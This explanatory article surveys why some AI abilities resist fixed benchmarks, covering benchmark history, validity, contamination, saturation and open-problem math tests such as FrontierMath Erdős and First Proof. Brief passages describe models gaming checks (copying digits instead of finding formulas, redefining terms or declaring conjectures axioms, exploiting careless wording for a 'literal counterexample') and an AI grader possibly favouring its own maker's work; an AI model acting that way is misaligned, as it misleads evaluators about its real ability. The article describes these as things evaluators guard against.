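# Benchmark-resistant capabilities: abilities of AI models that may never have an agreed test fixed in advance

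## What a benchmark fixes in advance

Benchmark-resistant capabilities are abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) models that fit badly into standard tests. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule, both fixed before the test. Different people can run it on different models and compare the results. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments have begun to rely on them. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, as Reuel notes in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025).

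Some abilities are hard to test with a benchmark fixed in advance, including making discoveries, producing work of aesthetic value, doing dangerous things, meeting one person's particular needs, and completing long projects in the real world. An ability is benchmark-resistant when no benchmark for it is both widely accepted as a measure of that ability and gives nearly the same result no matter who runs it. The term is descriptive and not established in the field.

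Suppose an ordinary benchmark has 100 arithmetic word problems. One file holds the questions and another holds the answer key, with one number per question. A program sends each question to a model, extracts the final number from the reply, compares it with the key and counts the matches. A model with 83 matches scores 83%. Anyone who has the two files can run the same program on another model next year and compare the scores. Nobody has to judge the replies during the test, because whoever wrote the questions and the key already decided what to ask and which answers are correct.

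A test can have all its files and a working program and still not be a benchmark, because people also have to accept it as one. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) includes in its definition that a community of researchers has adopted the test as a shared way to compare methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) likewise defines benchmarks as data sets and metrics that people take to represent a task.

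### Speech, translation and the common task framework

In the mid-1980s, many funders had grown wary of AI research because it often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, proposed stricter evaluation as a remedy. He enlisted the government's standards institute to build shared collections of recorded speech, and he judged his programme by how well systems recognised the speech. One early collection, TIMIT, had about five hours of audio, with 630 speakers each reading ten sentences such as "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." A first version came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*.

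Fred Jelinek at IBM promoted the same idea under the name "common task framework". As Raji and colleagues describe it, the framework has public training examples with correct labels, enrolled competitors who try to work out a rule for predicting the labels, and a referee that scores the rules they submit. It answered an old accusation that the field was deceived by the glamour of would-be theories. Funders could now watch error rates fall. The linguist Kenneth Church recalled that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Major breakthroughs stayed rare, but people could see which small changes helped, and those changes added up. Machine translation adopted the framework with DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data, and information retrieval and face recognition followed. Before the shared face database of the 1990s, the standards institute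 reported, nobody could make informed comparisons between face-recognition algorithms.

The tasks in these early successes were narrow and practical, such as transcribing a recording or translating a sentence. Anyone who doubted a transcription test could ask whether its recordings resembled the ones that mattered.

### Five requirements

The arithmetic test and the speech tests work because they meet five requirements, each of which can fail while the others hold.

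1. Someone can write the tasks down beforehand. They are pre-specified, meaning settled before anyone sees a model's output.
2. The scoring does not depend on who scores. A test that gives nearly the same result whoever runs and scores it is researcher-independent.
3. People agree that the score stands for the ability.
4. Others can repeat the test and compare models with it.
5. The test survives publication: it still works, and does no harm, once the tasks are public.

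The second requirement separates benchmarks from the Turing test, in which a human judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws this contrast because the outcome of a Turing test depends heavily on the judge's interpretation. The paper also describes a weakness in the fourth requirement that affects even respectable benchmarks. Under the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, small changes in the choice of tasks can change how methods rank, so a method's lead may be due more to the tasks chosen than to the method itself.

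Most abilities that are hard to benchmark fail more than one requirement. The table lists the main requirement each one fails. It splits discovery in two because solving a known problem and choosing a new one fail different requirements.

| Ability | Requirement it mainly breaks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems nobody has solved | Repetition and comparison | A published solution spoils the problem for testing later models |
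| Choosing questions that matter | Tasks written down beforehand | Finding the task is the ability |
| Producing work of aesthetic value | Scoring that does not depend on the scorer | Competent readers disagree about the same text |
| Serving one person's needs | Agreement on what the score stands for | A good average over many people may mean little for this person |
| Doing dangerous things | Survival of publication | Detailed public tasks and answers could help an attacker |
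| Carrying long work through in the real world | Repetition and comparison | Runs cost a lot, and live services change between them |

### Validity, contamination and saturation

Ordinary benchmarks fail too, and it is easy to mistake their failures for resistance.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. Educational testing dealt with validity long before AI research did, because examiners can observe a pupil's answers but not the pupil's reading comprehension. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) uses that field's definition, under which validity concerns the interpretation of a score for a particular use, so a test can be valid for one purpose but not for another.

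Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it listed a GPQA score of 87% as its evidence for "graduate-level reasoning". From the same score, one reader might conclude that the model reasons like a graduate student, another that it can write a research paper, and another just that it can help with school homework. Reuel doubts that the score shows even graduate-level reasoning, since picking an option need not involve reasoning and three sciences are a small part of graduate study.

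Even a narrow test may not show how well a system serves its users. Speech researchers long used word error rate, the share of words a system gets wrong. But Interactive AI Magazine points out that a system that gets 15% wrong may still serve its users well if the errors fall on words like "uh" or if later software catches them.

There is also a statistical side to validity. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who averages right answers has silently adopted a theory from human testing, in which

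observed score = true score + random error.

The errors are assumed to average zero and to be unrelated to ability, so they cancel out over repeated testing. That is a fair approximation for people, but a language model's errors shift systematically with the question's phrasing, the model's settings and the surrounding text. A more realistic equation adds a term for each of these. When a benchmark words each question only one way, its author has fixed the phrasing as well as the questions, and the phrasing term may not cancel out.

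Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the answers can score well from memory. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that removing exact copies would not solve the problem, because close paraphrases also leak into training data. They add that any task precise enough to benchmark is precise enough to train for.

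All this suggests keeping tests secret, as statisticians advised decades ago, but machine learning researchers ignored the advice and put their test sets on the internet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says of the resulting benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 public benchmarks with 8 private ones and found that secrecy had little effect on how soon a benchmark stopped being useful, while curation by experts did help. With only eight private benchmarks, this is weak evidence that secrecy is useless, but it is better evidence that leaks are not the main reason benchmarks stop being useful.

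The main thing is progress. Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how a single question loses its use:

separating power = f(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure).

Here f is a function that peaks at zero, capability refers to the best current models, and exposure rises from 0 to 1 as the question leaks or developers tune their models to its format. A question separates models best when it is about as hard as they can manage. As models improve past that point, a fixed question separates them less well, even if nothing is wrong with the question itself.

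Akhtar and colleagues measured the effect on whole benchmarks. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the expected sampling error in that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a test of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 90%, the index is about 0.8 if the fifth-best scores 88% and about 0.02 if it scores 80%. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high saturation.

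The ranking behind that count is more reliable than the count itself. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. And since the index measures only the gap, a benchmark on which five models all score about 30% also counts as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, which a better model can end.

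Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly scores on a hard test can rise. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from difficult questions across many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues presented it in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. The best scores have since risen several-fold, though Kapoor and colleagues still listed the test as unsaturated in May 2026.

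Neither the low first score nor the later rise is evidence of a resistant ability. When models scored 8%, the exam was difficult, but it was still an ordinary benchmark with written questions and an answer key. As scores rise, it becomes less useful because models can do more of the tasks in it. Akhtar and colleagues observe that saturation of a valid benchmark means the task can count as solved, which is about the best outcome for a test. With a resistant ability, the problem arises earlier, when someone tries to write the exam.

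### Can any data set stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues made the best-known case that there are things no benchmark can measure, even in principle. Their paper's title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. After walking through several rooms, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. The paper criticizes how researchers had come to treat ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of nine English language tasks, as measures of visual understanding and language understanding in general.

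The argument starts from the common task framework, which worked because its tasks were real jobs. One can check a set of recordings against the job of transcription, but "understanding" names no particular job, so the builders of a general benchmark have nothing to check their choice of tasks against. In practice they use what is easily available. The resulting collection is specific, finite and tied to a context, and a score on it supports claims about that collection but not the wider claim about understanding. For example, *Datasets* reports that the version of ImageNet most researchers use has 1,000 categories, of which 118 are breeds of dog and three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

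It seems hard to dispute that these collections were arbitrary, but it is less clear that no collection could do better. School exams are finite too, and examiners can still draw sensible conclusions from them about what a pupil can do elsewhere, provided they have a theory that connects the answers to the ability. Raji and colleagues themselves complain that nobody chose the tasks with reference to such a theory, and Liu and colleagues and Jo and Wilson have since tried to say what one would look like for AI. If they succeed, a data set could be decent evidence of general ability, even if it is not the same thing as that ability.

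*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that inherent limits of the method make benchmark scores highly unsuitable for measuring general competence. It also concluded in February 2025 that language models lacked robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. That conclusion is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the argument about method does not depend on it. Matthias Bethge, an AI researcher at the University of Tübingen, told Communications of the ACM, in *How Do You Measure AI*, that static tests for predefined abilities "fall short" with systems built for versatility.

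*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) says that case-by-case evaluation, an alternative to benchmarks, rarely scales. Kapoor and colleagues expect benchmarks to miss more as models grow more capable, and they recommend close study of a few long runs on real tasks. But they offer this as a complement to benchmarks, which is a much weaker position than saying that some abilities will never have a benchmark.

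### Three strengths of "this cannot be benchmarked"

Some abilities are defined in a way that rules out a test fixed in advance. One example is the ability to find a worthwhile question that nobody has asked. Once a test author writes a question down, it has been asked, so no fixed list of tasks can include an unasked one. Judges could still assess the questions a model produces, but only afterwards, so the test would no longer be pre-specified. Showing that an ability cannot have a pre-specified test requires an argument from its definition, and failed benchmarks are not enough. The conclusion also applies only to that definition. Predicting which of a set of old questions turned out to matter is testable, but it is a different ability.

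In other cases a test is conceivable, but disagreement or prohibition blocks it. Anyone can write a hundred prompts for short stories, but readers don't agree on how to rank the results. For dangerous abilities, laws or caution keep people from running the most direct test and publishing its details. This can change, since readers may come to accept a convention for ranking stories, and a government can run a dangerous test in secret, though outsiders cannot check it.

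Sometimes nobody has built the test yet. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take a human expert several hours at most, and still defeat the models. The essay says that combination is obsolete and recommends dropping any one element. At a staff retreat, for instance, Epoch's researchers laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%. Testers can also use hard-to-grade work if they borrow a grading practice that people already trust. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones, and hardly anyone remarked that this was unusual for a benchmark. Rubrics (written lists of scoring criteria)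 and AI graders are attempts to do something similar without the judges.

The obstacles here are mostly time, money and access. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* gives the example of AI research and development, where realistic tests need expensive computing and the most consequential work happens inside companies, out of outsiders' view. Esposito and Zhang expect such obstacles to grow. Their model assumes that questions near the frontier of ability become more expensive to write, because fewer experts can write them, and that a private producer earns only part of a good benchmark's value to others. Their conclusion that too few good tests will exist rests more on these assumptions than on measurement. If the assumptions are roughly right, some feasible benchmarks could stay unbuilt for a long time, and outsiders would struggle to tell the abilities they would have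 measured from abilities that resist testing.

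## Testing for discovery with problems nobody has solved

An answer key can contain only answers that somebody already knows, so a test that relies on one can show that a model reaches known results on its own, but not that it can find new ones. A correct answer to an unsolved problem would be a discovery, but the scoring program would have nothing to compare it with.

Most attempts to get around this are in mathematics, where people can often agree that an answer is right even if nobody knew it beforehand. Some test builders write programs that check a proposed answer directly, or ask for proofs that a computer can check line by line. Others use problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published, and have experts or several AI models grade the answers.

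### Answers that a program can check

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their columns. Until 2026 nobody had found one with 668 rows. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill such a grid, so trying them all is hopeless. But to check a finished grid, a program only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows, which a laptop can do quickly.

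A verifier is a program that checks a proposed solution without a known answer to compare it with. The research group Epoch AI built a set of problems that relies on verifiers, called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Working mathematicians propose the problems, an editorial board of three mathematicians judges whether they are significant enough, and each problem gets its own verifier. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, some verifiers just test a whole-number solution to an equation, while others need specialised mathematical software. Epoch runs each leading model four times on every problem.

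HorizonMath, which had 101 problems in its first version, works on the same principle. Solving one of its problems means constructing an object that nobody has constructed, finding a better solution to an optimization problem, or finding an exact formula for a number. To check a formula, the verifier computes its value to many digits and compares it with a reference value. A model could match the digits without finding a formula, by copying them into its answer or writing code that computes them numerically, so a language model screens the answers for such tricks. Even without tricks, a match could be a coincidence. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that HorizonMath's makers therefore treat an accepted formula as a conjecture until someone proves it.

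The main drawback of verifiers is that they don't work for most open problems, which ask for a proof that something holds in every case. A short program can't test such a proof. A verifier can confirm that a matrix has the right properties, but not that no such matrix exists, so if the object a problem asks for doesn't exist, no model can pass. Epoch roughly guesses that this is true of at least 10% of its problems and probably less than 40%, so a perfect solver might score anywhere between 60% and 90%, and nobody could tell that it was perfect. At the launch in July 2026, for example, Epoch included a problem that amounted to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, although mathematicians had no consensus on whether the conjecture was true.

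Automatic checking also leaves a fair amount to human judgement, as Epoch AI's change log for the set shows. In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers could miss correct solutions, and another because it no longer seemed notable enough. On 11 August it credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23. The solvers had used AI, and one of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. The next day Epoch provisionally credited AI with the 668-row Hadamard matrix, which three people and Anthropic's model Claude had produced. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone. Finding out what the AI contributed to the matrix takes a controlled run, because a verifier can establish only that the matrix is correct.

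### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step. A test author only needs to state a conjecture in Lean, and the model must prove or disprove it. This allows tests to include many problems that no verifier could handle, and the model can still pass if the conjecture turns out to be false.

FrontierMath Erdős is the most careful test of this kind so far. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting, a choice he calls very personal. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum),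 so one new insight might conceivably settle all seven.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A program called Comparator then checks the submission in a separate sandbox. It verifies that the model proved exactly the original statement, that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the kernel accepts the whole proof when run from scratch. This stops a model from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or from declaring the conjecture an axiom.

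A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%). The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. One of Astra's solutions answers a question that goes back to Erdős's first paper with Paul Turán. The question concerns how many different primes must divide at least one of the sums formed by adding *n* different whole numbers in every possible pair. Erdős and Turán showed that the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √*n*. The proof took 16 hours and cost $247.

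Two solutions are weak evidence for ranking models. If all five models were equally able and luck decided which one solved each of the two problems, the same model would solve both one time in five. Better evidence for Astra's lead comes from extra attempts that Epoch made outside the official run, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Astra solved both problems every time it tried them, and Bloom's first impression was that its six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

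| Problem | What Astra established | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof: graphs close enough to two-colourable never need more than three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof: the primes dividing pairwise sums grow faster than log *n* | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof: *n* numbers whose subsets all have different sums can fit below any chosen fraction of 2^*n*, for some *n* | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
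| 548 | Proof: a graph averaging more than *k* − 2 connections per point contains every tree with *k* points | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof: every rational exponent from 1 up to (but not including) 2 is the growth rate for some forbidden two-colourable graph | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The five solutions took over $220,000 of computing in all, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. That is about $44,000 per solved problem instead of $10,000, though some of the money was spent solving the same problems again. Most of the rest was spent on failures. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures and solved none. On this evidence, spending more leads to more solutions, but not many more.

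Epoch also had to correct its accounting of the fixed budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch later recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, since Astra's budget tool showed about $140 left when actual spending had reached $300, and Astra might have worked differently if the tool had been accurate.

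A more serious weakness is that the score mixes the ability to find a proof with the ability to write it in Lean. A model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it, especially if the argument relies on theorems missing from Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane. The solution ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive one deep result that the prose version could cite. A zero on FrontierMath Erdős is therefore weaker evidence about mathematical ability than a success is.

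*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. In an earlier project, George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the system had unambiguously resolved. For one of the other three problems, the outcome depended on which meaning of "density" the formal statement used.

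Statements are much shorter than proofs, though, and someone has to check each one only once, however many models attempt it. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When the statement and the proof both pass their checks, agreement can come very quickly. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a formal proof by Levent Alpöge in November 2026. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative then certified both the statement and the proof, with no journal referee involved. This method comes closer to being researcher-independent than any other way of grading open problems.

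### How open problems run out

People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, a quarter of the test, by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom had drawn up the list less than three months earlier. Astra had solved five of the 17 in Epoch's first attempts, and many of the solutions came in a large release of proofs by OpenAI in October. The page still showed 17 solved on 23 November.

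Answers to ordinary benchmarks leak by accident, but a success here produces an answer that mathematicians want to read, so it naturally leads to publication. Epoch could keep its own models' proofs secret, but it can't control whether anyone else who solves the problem publishes the solution.

A problem remains usable after its solution is published for any model whose training data ends before then, because the models work offline and can't look the solution up. At the end of October, the latest published cutoff among the models Epoch had tested was June 2026, and all 68 conjectures were still usable for all of them. Models trained later may have the proofs in their training data. Epoch plans to drop any conjecture whose solution was public before a model's cutoff and to compare all models on the rest.

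Suppose a model with training data up to November 2026 solves 3 of the 51 remaining conjectures. Its score of 6% isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because both conjectures Astra officially solved are among the 17 that drop out. On the remaining 51, Astra and the other four models all scored zero. Epoch's rule makes the comparison fair (6% against 0%), but it also removes the only difference that the first run found between the models. It also can't show how much better the new model is, since a model that narrowly missed several of the 51 and a model that made no progress both score zero.

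The remaining conjectures are probably also harder, because the 17 were the first to be solved while many people and systems were trying the whole list. A model that would have solved 10% of the original 68 might well solve fewer than 10% of the 51, so flat scores over several generations of models could hide real progress. Adding new problems from Bloom's website would bring the test back to its original length, but its scores still wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones, because Bloom had already taken what looked like the hardest and most interesting tenth.

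A problem still provides some information after it has been solved. If a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, that is evidence against the later model, and perhaps stronger evidence if the later model had a chance to read the solution. The set also records when each problem was solved, which is all that FrontierMath: Open Problems is meant to do. Epoch retires a problem from that set as soon as anyone solves it, so it publishes no percentage scores for individual models.

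### Solved problems that nobody has published

Mathematicians often prove a result months before they publish it. Until then, the problem has a solution and its author has some idea of how hard it is, but no model can have read the proof. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, collects such problems in batches of ten. A model has to work on them much as it would on an open problem.

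Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted the first batch in February 2026 as an experiment. *First Proof* contained ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They encrypted the answers and gave everyone about a week to try the questions. They had no formal grading scheme and said that the list should not count as a benchmark. The entries were hard to interpret. For some problems, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people, and the company admitted that its process was less clean than in a properly controlled evaluation. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and in some cases could not tell how much work the AI had done without human help.

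The organisers ran every system themselves for the second batch, which they graded in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Four systems got 24 hours for ten problems with proofs of up to eight pages. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The others were harnesses, programs that call publicly available models many times and combine the results. Thirty experts graded the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and didn't know which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees hesitated over an error, the organisers asked whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without another review. If so, the revision counted as minor.

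For seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. On a problem about random processes, one system impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human one. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

The most instructive case is a problem by Richard Schwartz about a variant of the paper Möbius band. Schwartz had published a solution to the original question after about four years of intermittent work. He wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew that solution could handle the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and several submissions borrowed his phrasing and even his labels without citing him. The answer had never been online, so there was no contamination in the narrow sense. The systems showed that they could recognise a relevant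 proof and adapt it to a new setting, which is a useful research skill but a different one from finding the central idea.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports the results of the third batch, in October, which raised the page limit for human proofs to 12. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers earned negative marks, so a system could score better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong answer. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. ProofCouncil, an academic harness, reached that mark on nine problems and GPT-6 Astra on seven. MerLean, another academic harness, reached it on four, Anthropic's Siege on three, and Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, on none. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's $36. Referees judged the citations adequate in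 four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

First Proof also notes that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. This isn't good evidence of a trend, and the three batches shouldn't be combined into one test of 30 problems. Nobody graded the first batch formally, and the second and third used different problems, length limits and marking. The organisers also tried the second batch's problems on several leading models beforehand, and those models solved none of the ten finally selected. If organisers keep screening problems against the latest models, the problems will get harder as the models improve. And if each batch is treated as a random draw of ten problems from a larger pool, a difference of two is about what chance alone would produce.

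Comparisons within a batch are much more reliable, since every system faced the same problems and the same referees. But adding a new model takes a lot of work, because it needs new referee reports and, once the organisers publish the solutions, new problems. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027.

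### Panels of AI graders

AI graders remove the need to book thirty experts. *OpenProblemBench*, by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), has 82 open problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, and the newest is about a year old. A model has up to 12 hours to write a solution in ordinary prose. Four other AI runs then independently review the solution against the original problem statement, without a reference solution, and decide whether it solves the problem, makes partial progress or makes no progress.

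GPT-6 Astra came first under every grader, but its solve rate depended on the grader. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 15 of Astra's 82 solutions (18%), Kimi K3 accepted 13 (16%), and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max accepted 9 each (11%). Only eight solutions passed all four graders. The ranking of the other models also changed with the grader.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous grader of its own solutions and of those from Astra, which comes from the same company. Yet it accepted only one solution from GLM-5.3 and two from Qwen3.8-Max, while the other graders accepted between five and seven from each. It may favour work that resembles its own. It may also be better at mathematics than the other graders, and so able to follow Astra's harder proofs and spot errors they missed. The scores are consistent with either explanation. Li and colleagues say that independent experts would have to check the results, and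 that agreement among the graders does not show how often they are wrong, since they may make the same errors.

An experiment on First Proof's second batch gives some idea of how much the choice of reviewer matters. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles, AI agents reviewing their own intermediate results rejected 3 of 831. A separate AI verifier then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The sample was not random, so the rates are only indicative. The full system also recorded nine solved problems on First Proof's third batch, the same number as ProofCouncil, but the two counts are not comparable because the system's own verifier had accepted its nine and no expert had graded them.

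UQ combines machine and human grading to test models on 500 unanswered questions from online communities. An automatic screen filters the models' answers, and community volunteers verify the ones that pass. This way experts spend less time on hopeless answers, but a model can't get a final score until the volunteers have checked the rest.

AI panels also have a weakness at the selection stage, where somebody has to establish that a problem is still open, because a literature search can miss an obscure solution. The mix of problems also affects the score. With Qwen3.8-Max as grader, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems and one of the 46 mathematics problems. Li and colleagues attribute this gap largely to their selection, which favoured broad, long-standing conjectures in mathematics and extensions of specific constructions in physics. A different mix could change the headline figure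 by more than the choice of grader did.

### Tao's complaints about announced results

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao described the problems with relying on AI companies' announcements instead of tests like these. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much human guidance the model received. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Tao (2026) says in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most of the evidence was not gathered "under controlled scientific conditions".

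Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős in response to these complaints and added their own, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Their fixed set deals well with cost and human guidance, because every official attempt has the same published limits and no person intervenes. But the score describes only one level of elicitation, meaning the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get the best out of a model. Astra disproved problem 1, the oldest on the list, but the result isn't included in its official score because it went $105 over the cost limit.

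Using open problems only partly solves contamination. A model cannot have memorised a complete solution to an open problem, but it can still combine published ideas, as human mathematicians do. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that even a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed. Solving an open problem therefore does not establish that the proof contains a significant new idea, and experts can take a long time to judge whether it does.

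A fixed list helps most against reporting bias, because the organisers name all the problems in advance and report on every one, including the failures. (FrontierMath: Open Problems now does this a little less fully, because its website stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June 2026.) OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 problems, shows how much the failures matter. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls it perhaps the biggest single day in the history of mathematics, but also reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and that 63% of the 372 were full solutions. That makes roughly 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. The number of results is still remarkable, but a reader who saw only the successes could not have known the rate. It is harder to judge how much humans guided the model, because OpenAI published its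 prompts for only ten of the proofs.

A fixed list does not remove the bias from choosing its problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this bias by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They gave OpenAI models up to three passes at each conjecture, with each pass typically costing less than two dollars. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55, and 84% of these passed a review by another run of the same model. If those reviews were right, the models settled just over half of the conjectures, compared with Astra's 3% on Bloom's list.

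Much of that gap must come from the problems. Bloom picked conjectures that had mostly resisted decades of effort, while many of the random ones were a few months old and perhaps only the people who posed them had tried to solve them. The standard of proof was also much lower for the random conjectures, since neither experts nor Lean checked the solutions. Some of those solutions relied on careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture about graphs with a single-point graph, which the conjecture was presumably meant to exclude, and labelled this a "literal counterexample".

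## Choosing questions and judging whether a result matters

Every test built on open problems starts with a conjecture that someone wrote down and thought worth settling. Lean can check a proof of the conjecture, but someone still has to find the question, invent the concepts needed to state it, and judge whether the answer matters.

Concepts are the clearest case, because a definition is neither true nor false. Lean accepts the definition of a Sidon set (no two pairs with the same sum), but it would also accept a definition of sets in which no two pairs have sums that differ by 17. Sidon sets are the better concept because people keep finding good questions about them, which nobody could have predicted from the definition alone. Seven of those questions are on Bloom's list.

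Good questions may also become scarce. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a warning that people are now using up fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

### Why the verdict comes later

Johannes Kepler spent years trying out relationships on Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, including musical and geometric ones. He found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, or T² = kr³. Anyone with the data could check this at once, but its importance became clear only through the work of Isaac Newton, who was born after Kepler died. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²r/T². Substituting kr³ for T² gives 4π²/(kr²), so the Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested to Tao that language models could do Kepler's kind of search wherever there are data to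 check the guesses against. That seems plausible, but a judge in Kepler's day would have had little reason to rank the relationship between year and distance above his other ideas.

Tao divides solving a problem into five stages. The first three are generating a proof, verifying it, and explaining it clearly. In the fourth, digestion, other mathematicians absorb the proof and use it in their own work. In the last, which Tao considers the slowest and most valuable, the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Lean covers verification, and First Proof's referees graded explanation. Digestion is harder to test because it consists of other people changing what they do, which an author can encourage by writing well but can't do for them.

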